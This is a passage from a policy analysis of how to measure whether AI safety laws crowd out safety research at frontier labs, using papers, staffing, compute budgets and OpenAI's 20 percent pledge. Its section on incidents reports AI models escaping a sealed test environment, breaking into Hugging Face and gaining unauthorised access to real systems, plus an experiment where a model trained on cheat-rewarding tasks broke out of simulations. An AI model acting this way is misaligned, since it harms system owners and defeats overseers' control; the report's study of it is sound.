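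The companies also influence what outsiders publish about them. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they worry about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, a Russian-language account of the Reuters report, adds that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve the reports of new evaluators, though it says they choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. It also reports that OpenAI says it usually removes confidential information but doesn't demand full control over the text. The EU Code generally calls for external evaluators, so it should create more of this work, but the extra work may never appear as papers if evaluators need a company's approval to publish.

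### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting work as safety research when it mainly makes models more capable. Richard Ren and colleagues used the word in the title of a 2024 paper on whether AI safety benchmarks measure safety progress. Silva and Oduro cite the paper as their reason for classifying general reliability improvements separately.

Research on training models with human feedback is hard to classify as either safety or capability research. Delaney and colleagues, who see no clear boundary between the two, note that researchers first developed it as a safety technique. It also made chatbots far more helpful, which is why companies want it. Papers on human feedback make up 31 of their 80, and Conmy thought the category covered almost any paper on the later stages of training that mentioned aligning something. Without that category, the total drops to 49, and interpretability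 becomes the largest category, at 39 percent.

Legal duties could encourage safetywashing. The EU Code's commitment on resources gives a company that wants to look generous a reason to describe more of its work as safety. The number of safety papers it publishes would then rise through relabelling, without any crowding in.

Investigators can limit the problem by asking whether the company would have wanted each paper's result even if it cared nothing about safety. It clearly would have wanted better training on human feedback. It probably would not have wanted a test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, although Delaney and colleagues point out that testers often have to make a model more capable at a task to test it properly. Interpretability falls in between, because understanding a model better could also help a company improve it. Investigators should report a broad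 count that includes the doubtful papers and a strict count that leaves them out. If only the broad count rises after a law takes effect, safetywashing is the more likely explanation.

### A better series

A more reliable indicator would start with a fixed list of sources for each company, including its main research page, any separate safety sites, team blog posts, preprints and conference papers. If a company opens a new site, the investigator should add it to the list and check whether the older sites used to carry the same kind of work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) offer a useful model in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, which compares safety and ethics papers. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to safety, so they supplemented an existing collection with papers from the websites of 35 safety labs and individual researchers. Their 1,780 safety papers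 run up to July 9, 2025, just over three weeks before the EU's duties began, so the collection is a good baseline.

Relying on conferences alone would miss much of the work that the laws affect. Of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers, only 28 were mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. Feakins and colleagues list recent research on safety cases for alignment by government institutes, nonprofits and AI companies, and report that none of it has undergone formal peer review. Journals would also miss much of the work. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, describes a study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis of 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never produced a paper or preprint with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. The study didn't count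 blog posts, where many of these companies publish.

Publication counts also need a consistent definition of each company. Delaney and colleagues excluded Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023, and included its work after that. DeepMind's count could therefore jump in 2023 even if neither group published more. Strauss and colleagues combined Google and DeepMind throughout, which avoids the jump but includes researchers whose work is far from frontier models. Combining them for every year is better for tracking change.

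Each paper should carry the date it was first posted anywhere. When a paper had several versions, Strauss and colleagues generally kept the peer-reviewed one, which makes sense for counting citations but can shift a paper's date by many months. A paper posted in November 2025 and presented at a conference in July 2026 belongs before California's law.

The investigator should then weight each paper by authorship in the two ways described above, and sort topics by whether a law requires work on them, so that the series can be used to compare required and unrequired topics. Papers on biological weapons would count as required under both California's law and the EU Code, and papers on bias usually under neither. Interpretability methods can serve almost any topic, so a paper on them should count as required only if its abstract connects the work to a listed risk. Researchers may start to mention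 listed risks more often once the laws make them fashionable, and reading a sample of full papers would show whether the work changed or only the abstracts.

Those topic counts will be small. Delaney and colleagues counted nine evaluation papers from three companies over 31 months, or about 3.5 a year. If the underlying rate stayed the same, chance alone would produce seven or more papers in about one year out of 15, so even a doubling would be weak evidence. A few people can also account for much of a company's output. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight had published five or more of the papers that Ioannidis counted. The count could fall just as sharply if two such people left for a rival as if they spent a year preparing for audits. As with job postings, an investigator would have to combine several companies and years.

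Following individual researchers from year to year could show who stopped publishing when a law took effect, but only for a minority of them. In Roytburg and Miller's set, 22 percent of authors had contributed to more than one paper.

Investigators should count system cards separately from safety papers, because the number of system cards mostly reflects how many models a company releases. Otherwise, a company that released twice as many models would seem to have doubled its safety research. Strauss and colleagues excluded them for OpenAI and Anthropic.

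System cards also vary widely. In 2025 Google released a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model as a public preview, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The lawmakers complained that the card gave no substantive detail about external evaluations. Other system cards describe new tests. The separate count should record the delay between a model's release and its card, and whether the card describes a method the company hadn't published before, since the task rule treats only the part describing a new method as hybrid work.

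Leaving out system cards would create a different error. A team that used to write a paper about each new evaluation may now describe it only in the system card, because only the card has a deadline. The number of papers would then fall while the amount of research stayed the same. An investigator should check whether new methods in system cards increased by a similar amount before attributing a decline in evaluation papers to crowding out.

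### How long the effect takes to appear

When a law moves a researcher to compliance work, their nearly finished papers still come out. The next project is lost, but the loss doesn't show up in publications until its paper would have come out. Safety projects vary too much for a precise figure, but it is reasonable to assume six to 12 months of research, followed by three to six months of writing, internal approval and possibly an embargo. The lag from starting a project to first posting is therefore about nine to 18 months. Waiting for a conference adds about seven more months, based on the gap between NeurIPS's deadline and its meeting, and journals can take longer.

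The table applies this assumption to the main laws. Each range runs from when the shortest lost project would have been published to when the longest would have been.

| Rule | Duties begin | Effect appears in first postings | Effect appears at conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | May 2026 to February 2027 | December 2026 to September 2027 |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | October 2026 to July 2027 | May 2027 to February 2028 |
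| New York RAISE Act; Illinois SB 315, first stage | January 2027 | October 2027 to July 2028 | May 2028 to February 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315, audits | January 2028 | October 2028 to July 2029 | May 2029 to February 2030 |

Given these dates, none of the four studies could have detected an effect of the laws. Silva and Oduro collected papers from 2026 but excluded them because several conferences hadn't yet published their proceedings. The EU's duties could have begun to affect a preprint series in mid-2026, and California's only in the autumn. If a developer was already publishing fewer safety papers in spring 2026, California's law would be an unlikely cause, unless the company had abandoned nearly finished projects. Steady output through 2026 would be equally weak evidence that the law did no harm.

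The laws also come so close together that their effects will overlap. The effects of California's law should be fully visible in first postings by July 2027, and those of New York's and Illinois's laws should start to appear that October. For about three months, papers should reflect the two earlier laws but not the later ones. There may be no such period, though, because companies can reassign people before a duty begins.

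The assumed lag could also be too long if AI does more of the research, or too short if the approval process becomes stricter. An investigator could check by asking researchers when they started the projects behind a few dozen recent safety papers. Short updates such as those on Anthropic's alignment site probably appear sooner than full papers, so they may give the earliest published sign that a team has stopped working on something.

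## Budgets and computing power

Developers decide how much money and computing power safety research gets long before the research produces a paper. If a law led a company to move resources from research to required tests, its internal budgets could show the change within a quarter.

Computing power, or compute, is especially informative because a chip that is running one experiment can't run another, so companies have to ration chips and record who uses them. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI's leaders reassessed each team's compute budget every quarter, and that researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews. A company with a system like this should be able to calculate how much compute its safety researchers used last quarter and how many of their requests it refused. If refusals rose just as tests required by regulation began,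 that would be fairly direct evidence of crowding out.

Almost no information about companies' safety research budgets and computing power is public. Total research compute gives rivals a hint about the size of a company's next model, and companies are wary of sharing even far less revealing information. When OpenAI published data on its models' progress in late 2026, it stressed the data's "competitive sensitivity" in *People must remain in control of the future*. A company that didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's question about safety staff has little reason to disclose its safety budget.

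Anthropic's draft prospectus for selling shares to the public didn't disclose what the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic did warn investors that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. Crowding out through the budget would happen through this competition, but companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show how often the competition hurts research.

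Reported safety spending may also depend on the audience, since regulators and safety-minded staff would like to see it high, while investors may prefer it low. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi concluded from the public version of the prospectus that Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the company might count more of its spending as safety in a report to regulators.

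### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

The best-documented case began before any of the laws applied. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by cofounder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

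In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to superintelligence alignment over four years, so the pledge would not grow with the company. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, used 25 in the first year and tripled its use every year after that. It would use 1,000 units over the four years, and could keep its promise in full by using 20 of them, or 2 percent, for alignment.

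The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent, and that senior executives routinely rejected its flex requests. In December 2023 the team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that a shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

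The sources were anonymous and disagreed about the cause. Five said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Sam Altman in the New Yorker, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes. According to Tech Brew, they reported that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. Older chips do less work per hour, so a share measured in chip-hours would overstate what the team received.

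OpenAI had already given its side in 2024, after five senators asked it to describe how it was meeting the 20 percent pledge or, if it wasn't, to state what percentage it was spending, according to the letter on Senator Schatz's website. OpenAI replied that it was still upholding the pledge over multiple years, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported, so it could avoid stating a percentage. It added that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team. Altman made the same point in a post that NDTV (2024) reproduced, promising at least 20 percent for "safety efforts across the entire company".

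The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's position, since OpenAI called the new team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligent systems, and described safety work on its existing products as separate. The term "safety efforts" could include testing and filtering ChatGPT, which would make the target far easier to reach.

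The 1 to 2 percent figure also does not prove that OpenAI broke the pledge as written. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under the second reading, the New Yorker's figure would have been on schedule, and the deadline is July 2027. Because the pledge fits such different amounts, it is nearly useless as an indicator.

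No AI safety law applied to OpenAI when the team ran short of compute, so regulation can't explain the shortage. Leike blamed the company's focus on products. An investigator who assumed that OpenAI would have kept its pledge in a later year without regulation would therefore find a large loss of research that no law had caused.

OpenAI's safety priorities also changed, although no law required it. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that emphasized testing models in development much more than theoretical work about future ones. If compute was reallocated to match, total safety compute could have stayed flat while the amount for research shrank, as could also happen under a law that required more tests.

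The reorganisation also made the budget harder to follow, because OpenAI moved the researchers into its wider research division. An indicator based on the team's own budget would have dropped to zero even if every researcher had continued the same work elsewhere in the company. Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (2024) considers the case for the move but notes that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

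### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides the most useful figure so far. About 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI R&D between July 13 and 20 went to safety, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share was about 12 percent for R&D that AI itself carried out. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

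Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly, which would create a time series. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data so they can monitor such figures, a check that OpenAI's pledge never had.

One week is a short sample, though, because the safety share falls while the company is training a large model and rises when training stops. Both happen often enough to matter. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, and Anthropic has delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If safety research uses 6 of 100 units and a pause removes 40 units of training, the safety share rises from 6 to 10 percent even though safety research uses no more computing power than before.

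*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg article by Ghaffary, also changed the figure's label. It reported the same 6 to 12 percent as compute for "safety monitoring", whereas Anthropic and the other reports described it as safety work in general. Anthropic does monitor its AI agents on a large scale, analysing more than a billion of their decisions in August, but running an established monitor is routine work. Someone who relied on the Bloomberg article could therefore wrongly conclude that none of the 6 percent was research.

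The share can be converted into dollars only roughly. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express. Six percent of the 2026 figure is $537 million, but that figure includes the cost of serving customers. If half of the spending went to R&D, which is only an assumption, the safety figure would be about $269 million. This estimate also applies the share from one week in July to the six months before it.

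Dollar amounts are also a poor guide to how many projects a company runs. In April 2026 Anthropic published a safety experiment in which nine AI agents worked for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap on their task, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. Cutting several million dollars of compute could end one large experiment or hundreds of small ones like this.

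### What the laws make visible

The EU Code of Practice is the only rule now in force that directly concerns how companies allocate budgets and computing power. It requires a signatory's management to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for systemic risk. These resources include staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge, but the Code sets no minimum for any of them. What counts as appropriate depends on the risks of the company's models, so two signatories could spend very different amounts and both comply.

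The public won't learn much about companies' safety spending from EU disclosures. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI give their safety frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office, which supervises the rules for general-purpose models. Neither document has to include total safety spending, and signatories publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. The European Commission can demand more information to check compliance, but it has to protect trade secrets. It could therefore learn how much compute a company gives to safety but be unable to publish the figure.

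The AI Act requires companies to state in their technical documentation the computing resources they used to train a model, and the AI Office can request that documentation. The figure covers the training of one model, not the many experiments around it, and does not show what share of a company's computing power goes to safety research.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a company to report what it spends on safety research or compliance. Both use training compute and revenue to decide which companies have the heaviest duties, but companies don't have to break down either figure by purpose. New York's new office could ask for more, since it can write rules.

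SB 53 could make a spending pledge enforceable if a company put it in its published framework. A company that promised a fifth of its compute to safety research, for example, would risk a fine if it didn't deliver, though even the maximum fine is tiny compared with the cost of the compute. A lawyer would probably still advise leaving the number out, and companies may now be less willing to make pledges like OpenAI's.

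### What counts as safety spending

Any company that does publish a figure has to decide what to include, and a few reasonable-looking choices can multiply the result.

Training methods that make a product usable, such as training on human feedback, are probably the largest category of work that serves both safety and capability. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for R&D: 6 mainly for safety, 10 equally for safety and capability, and 84 for capability. Anthropic's rule, which counts only the work done mainly for safety, gives a safety share of 6 percent. Counting half of the mixed work gives 11 percent, and counting all of it gives 16 percent. Anthropic's rule is best for studying crowding out, because a law is unlikely to change how much a company spends on work it needs for its product anyway. However, the rule will miss some safety research, such as interpretability work that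 also helps to improve a model.

If a company counts required evaluation runs as safety research, every new testing duty will look like crowding in. In Gan's scenario, a company's safety research falls from 5 to 4 percent of compute to make room for tests, but the company would still report 5 percent.

Grants to outside researchers can be large enough to far exceed other safety spending. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $1 billion in grants to offset some of the job losses it expects from AI (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). That equals 2 percent of a $50 billion compute budget. But the money is the foundation's, other organisations will spend it, and help for displaced workers isn't AI safety research. Even grants for safety research should be counted separately from in-house spending, because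 a company that closed an in-house project and paid a university to run a similar one would be doing less safety research itself, although the field might lose nothing.

Some companies also give researchers free use of their models. A company can value this access at the price customers pay or at the much lower cost of running the chips, and the higher value makes the gift look more generous.

### Share or amount?

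A company's safety share can fall while its safety research grows. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 near $50 billion, about three times its 2025 spending. Nobody has published a reliable figure for OpenAI's current safety share, so the table assumes the share was 1 percent in 2025 and safety compute then doubled. It also assumes that R&D took 60 percent of all compute in 2025 and 40 percent in 2026, because serving customers took up more.

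| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | $16.7 billion | $50 billion |
| Safety compute | $167 million | $333 million |
| Safety share of all compute | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| R&D compute | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Safety share of R&D compute | 1.7% | 1.7% |

If a company's safety compute and R&D compute both double while its total compute triples, safety's share of total compute falls by a third, but its share of R&D compute stays the same. The difference comes entirely from the growth in customers. Safety's share of total compute is therefore a poor indicator for any company whose product is becoming more popular, and its share of R&D compute is a better one.

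For crowding out, though, the amount matters more than either share, because $333 million pays for more experiments than $167 million, regardless of what the company spends on everything else. The share helps show whether safety research is keeping up with the work that makes models more capable, since a company could do more safety research every year and still fall behind.

The share of compute spent on safety can help estimate what a company would have spent without regulation. If OpenAI would have kept safety at 1 percent of all compute without a law, it would have spent $500 million on safety compute in 2026, $167 million more than the actual $333 million. If it would have kept the amount constant at $167 million, the actual spending would be a gain of $167 million. A constant share is plausible if managers budget by percentage, but less plausible if a team has too few people to use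 three times as much compute. Nobody outside the company knows which of these conditions applies to OpenAI.

Computing power should be measured in units of computing work, not dollars, because prices change. If compute became 20 percent cheaper between two years, $333 million in the second year would buy 2.5 times as much as $167 million in the first, not twice as much. Measuring work also accounts for older hardware, because an hour on an outdated chip would count for less than an hour on a new one.

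### The smallest useful disclosure

Three figures a year from each frontier developer would be enough to make compute a usable indicator: its total R&D compute, the share that went to safety, and the share that went to legally required tests. The compute left for safety research is then:

Safety research compute = total R&D compute × (safety share − required test share)

The table shows a made-up company before and after a law, in arbitrary units of compute.

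| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total R&D compute | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Safety share | 6% | 4% |
| Required test share | 1% | 2% |
| Required tests | 10 | 60 |
| Safety research | 50 | 60 |

The safety share alone would show a fall of a third. Combined with total compute, it would show that safety compute doubled from 60 to 120 units. An observer would also need the split between testing and research to see that tests took 50 of the 60 extra units and research gained only 10.

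The displacement ratio can be calculated directly, using compute in place of staff. Assume that required tests would have stayed at 10 units without the law, so the law added 50. If safety research would have stayed at 50 units, the ratio is −(60 − 50)/50, or −0.2, which is crowding in. If it would have grown to 100, the ratio is 0.8, and if it would have kept its 5 percent of R&D compute and reached 150, the ratio is 1.8. The disclosure doesn't show which of these counterfactuals is right. Several years of figures from before the law would help, so the first report should go back at least to 2024, before the EU's and California's duties began. Companies should be able to reconstruct those years from the records they keep to ration chips.

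All developers would need to use the same definition of safety research, and Anthropic's rule that evenly mixed work counts as capability work is a sensible start. R&D compute would include everything except serving customers, and grants would be excluded. Required testing would mean running an established test that a legal duty now covers, and companies would apply the current list of duties to earlier years too. Building a new test would count as safety research. Counting all hybrid work as research in this way gives only one of the two bounds on the displacement ratio. Reporting hybrid work as a fourth figure would give the other, but companies would find that figure much harder to calculate consistently.

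An annual figure would smooth out the pauses and large training runs that distort a weekly figure. Rivals would also learn less from it than from a quarterly figure, which could reveal when a company started training its next model.

Companies will still be least willing to publish their total R&D compute. They could instead report it as an index, with the first year set to 100. The company in the table would report 100 and 300, and its displacement ratio would stay the same, because dividing every amount by the same number doesn't change the ratio. Rivals would learn how fast the company's R&D compute was growing but not how much it had. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic plans to bring in could check the index against the company's records. If other developers refused to publish even an index, the European Commission or New York's new office could collect the figures confidentially and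 publish an industry total, though a total would hide any differences in how the laws affect individual companies.

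## Other causes that move the same indicators

Even if every frontier developer published its safety compute and let outsiders count its researchers, the figures would change for reasons unrelated to the law. Some of those reasons arose within weeks of legal deadlines in 2025 and 2026, so a chart marking each deadline would show sudden changes that the law did not cause.

### Growth

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the first nine months of 2026 it reached $33 billion, 13 times the revenue in the same months of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million over about the same period, while staff roughly tripled.

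Growth on this scale raises counts and lowers shares. If Anthropic's safety budget had tripled along with its staff, the budget would have fallen by 77 percent as a share of revenue. Neither change would be evidence of the law's effect.

Growth is also uneven. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second, according to Zvi. Since revenue for the first half of the year was $16.29 billion, it must have grown by nearly 150 percent in the second quarter. The EU's enforcement powers took effect in August, during this slowdown. If Anthropic hires in line with its revenue, its safety hiring would have slowed that autumn even if the European Commission had done nothing.

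The best way to control for a company's growth is to compare its safety researchers with its other researchers, because growth should raise the numbers of both and the laws give the other researchers few duties. Suppose a developer's capability research staff doubles from 300 to 600 while its safety research staff goes from 100 to 170. Growth alone predicts 200 safety researchers, 30 more than the developer has. The laws could explain the shortfall, but so could competition, since a decision to catch up with a rival's model would favour capability research.

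### Incidents and pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed environment during an evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and on July 30 it reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (tasks in which a model learns from rewards) for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). OpenAI also paused some training, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*.

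These pauses came around the start of EU enforcement. Any pause in training raises safety's share of compute. A pause in evaluations reduces the compute used for tests, so required testing could appear to fall in the month when the Commission could first enforce it.

Anthropic's large reassignment of staff came earlier and had a different cause. In early April its security team began a company-wide push because it had concluded that Anthropic's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and researchers rotated from model training to safeguards and security. The push took priority over research where necessary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer, before Anthropic disclosed the breaches.

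The EU Code commits its signatories, including Anthropic, to setting and meeting a security goal, so the task rule would count much of this work as compliance. There would be up to 150 more compliance workers in a May headcount than in a March one, and most of them would be gone by July. If Anthropic would have run the same push without any law, the 150 belong in both C₀ and C and cancel out. An investigator who left them out of C₀ would wrongly attribute a large increase in compliance work to the law. If 15 safety researchers had also moved, the investigator would calculate a displacement ratio of 0.1, even though the law had moved nobody.

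Anthropic gave only practical reasons for the push. Its Mythos model had become a target for well-resourced attackers, its staff were using many more autonomous agents, and its infrastructure was growing quickly. But a company has little reason to credit regulators in a post like this, and the Code had applied since August 2025, so the law may have contributed a little.

Incidents can also trigger legal duties, such as California's incident reporting requirement. The report is an effect of the law, since no one would have filed it otherwise, but sealing the test environments probably isn't, because the company had its own reasons to do so.

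The incidents led to safety research as well. Anthropic suspected that training tasks which reward cheating had contributed to them. It tested this by training a model on 80 such tasks, then running it through simulations based partly on that summer's breaches. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems. None of the public models tested in the same cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly. Loss of control is on California's list of risks, so a count of papers by topic would include this one as work on a required topic. Anyone who read the paper would see that the incidents prompted it, rather than the law, because the simulations draw on them.

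A later delay could distort the figures for early 2027. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next major model by more than a month to protect its technology from theft. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026), a Russian-language summary of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the new start date as January 2027 and reports that more than 100 specialists have moved to security teams. If this second-hand account is right, a large amount of training compute will come into use in the month when New York's and Illinois's duties begin, and safety's share of compute will drop even if safety research doesn't change.

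Monthly or quarterly figures should help separate the effects of an incident from those of a law. Teams usually return to the work that an incident interrupted, so its effect should be temporary, whereas a required quarterly filing should have a lasting one. Annual compute figures would hide this difference, so companies that publish them should also list the dates of pauses and staff reassignments. Some incidents also have lasting effects. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules on isolation and monitoring, which will take up staff time for as long as they last. For lasting changes like this, it is more useful to compare with developers that face the same laws but had no breach.

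### Competition

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, but anyone can check the claim by comparing the old and new pledges.

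A company that loosens its voluntary safety pledge has less reason to fund work like Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic's old scaling policy helped to produce. Its safety staff, its evaluation papers and the share of compute it gives to safety may all fall. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, less than two months after California's legal duties for AI developers began, so a fall in its safety research that spring could easily look like crowding out even if the policy change caused it.

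Competition probably drove the rewrite. Anthropic gave it as the main reason, and the pressure was visible more than a year before California's law passed. In July 2024, two researchers predicted that companies would discard their safety policies once the policies became inconvenient. Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to these policies, cites the prediction in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

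But the law may have encouraged companies to promise less, since California can fine a developer for breaking its published framework. Just before the law's duties took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework and kept its scaling policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

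Comparing a company's voluntary policy with its legal framework over time can help separate the causes. If a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, the company probably kept it out of the legal framework because of the law. If the promise later disappears from the voluntary policy too, competition is the more likely reason. On Gallagher's account, Anthropic left its detailed commitments out of the legal framework in late 2025 and dropped the pause commitment from the voluntary policy in February 2026. The first step may have made the second easier, since the company could still point to a framework that satisfied the law. Blaming competition for all of the loosening could therefore understate the law's effect.

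A weaker pledge is also poor evidence that safety work shrank. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Yet within months of dropping its commitment, Anthropic moved 150 engineers to security and related work and delayed training its next major model. Investigators should check whether safety research itself fell, and if so, whether the fall followed a rival's release or a legal deadline.

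### Earlier practice and anticipation

Some of the work the laws require predates them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American AI companies promised to publish and follow safety frameworks, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Gallagher. Anthropic lists testing by the British and American government institutes and by METR among its *voluntary commitments*. In a 2025 recruitment post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, its staff wrote that they were hiring because models had become more capable and could help people cause serious harm. They did not mention regulation. Work like this belongs in C₀ because the companies would have done it without the laws.

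Anticipation is work that a company does early because it expects a law. It belongs in C but not in C₀, even though it happens before the law takes effect. Outsiders can't easily distinguish it from work the company would have done without the law. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a fuller one in August, six months after the deadline it had set itself under the Seoul promise. The EU's duties also began that month, so either the old promise or the new law could have prompted the fuller version. The Future of Life Institute similarly found that five developers published or updated their frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

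The displacement ratio can depend heavily on which of the two explanations is right. Suppose a company had 25 compliance staff in mid-2025, 40 on the day before California's duties began and 45 six months later. Suppose also that the law caused it to lose 10 safety researchers over the whole year. If the company hired the first 15 compliance staff to satisfy its customers, the law added only 5 and the ratio is 10/5, or 2. If it hired them to prepare for the law, the law added 20 and the ratio is 10/20, or 0.5.

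Moving the baseline back to before anyone expected the law would capture changes made in anticipation of it, but would make the problem of growth worse. Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was $41 million, and what it did at that size is weak evidence of what it would have done in 2026 without regulation.

Documents written only to comply with the law offer a better check. Time that Anthropic's staff spend on its compliance framework is work the law added, while most of the time they spend on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, is not. Anthropic says many of those goals need large company-wide efforts, so voluntary work could grow quickly in the same years as legally required work. If a company uses one framework for both purposes, this check is impossible, and an investigator would have to ask its staff which parts they would have written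 without the law.

### Automation

AI now does part of the work that staff counts are meant to measure. In September 2026 Anthropic's models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase, according to Mint, and its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, so this doesn't mean its researchers are 45 times as productive. But if AI raises output per researcher, a company could publish more papers, which would suggest crowding in, while employing fewer researchers, which would suggest crowding out.

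Automation probably won't speed up all topics equally. In Anthropic's April experiment, the nine AI agents had a numerical target to improve on, which makes it easy to tell whether an idea has worked. Evaluations also produce scores, so automation may increase the number of evaluation papers faster than the number of papers on, for example, whether a safety case is convincing. The laws also call for evaluations, so an increase in evaluation papers after 2026 could come from either automation or regulation.

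Automating AI research may make models more capable faster than it makes them safer. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Anthropic listed this among the risks in its prospectus. If capability research speeds up first, safety's share of papers and projects will fall even if regulation draws no one away from safety research.

Compliance work can also, in principle, be automated. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to run evaluations, compile transparency reports, monitor for incidents and send disclosures to regulators, though they don't expect compliance costs to disappear. Their argument is a forecast and includes no measurements at AI developers.

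If they are right, the displacement ratio could rise while the harm to research stayed the same. Suppose a law creates work for 30 compliance staff and causes the company to lose 10 safety researchers, for a ratio of 0.33. Two years later, AI does the work of 20 of the compliance staff. The 10 researchers are still missing, because their job is to judge ambiguous test results, which AI can't yet do reliably. The ratio is now 10/10, or 1, although the company has lost no more research and its compliance costs have fallen. Compliance could also start to compete with safety research for computing power instead of people, and staff counts wouldn't show this because they leave out the chips that run the automated tests and monitors.

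O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some rules should take effect only once AI can handle compliance cheaply. This might reduce crowding out, but it would make any effect of the rules much harder to measure, because they would be timed to start when the automation arrives.

Output per person in work that the laws don't cover can help investigators estimate how much automation contributes. If a company's capability researchers each publish twice as many papers as they did two years ago, an investigator should expect a similar increase from its safety researchers even without any law. For compliance work, growth in the number of contracts processed per member of Anthropic's legal staff is a rough guide. Time records and compute figures for each task would be better, because they would show what people and machines each did.

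### Rival employers

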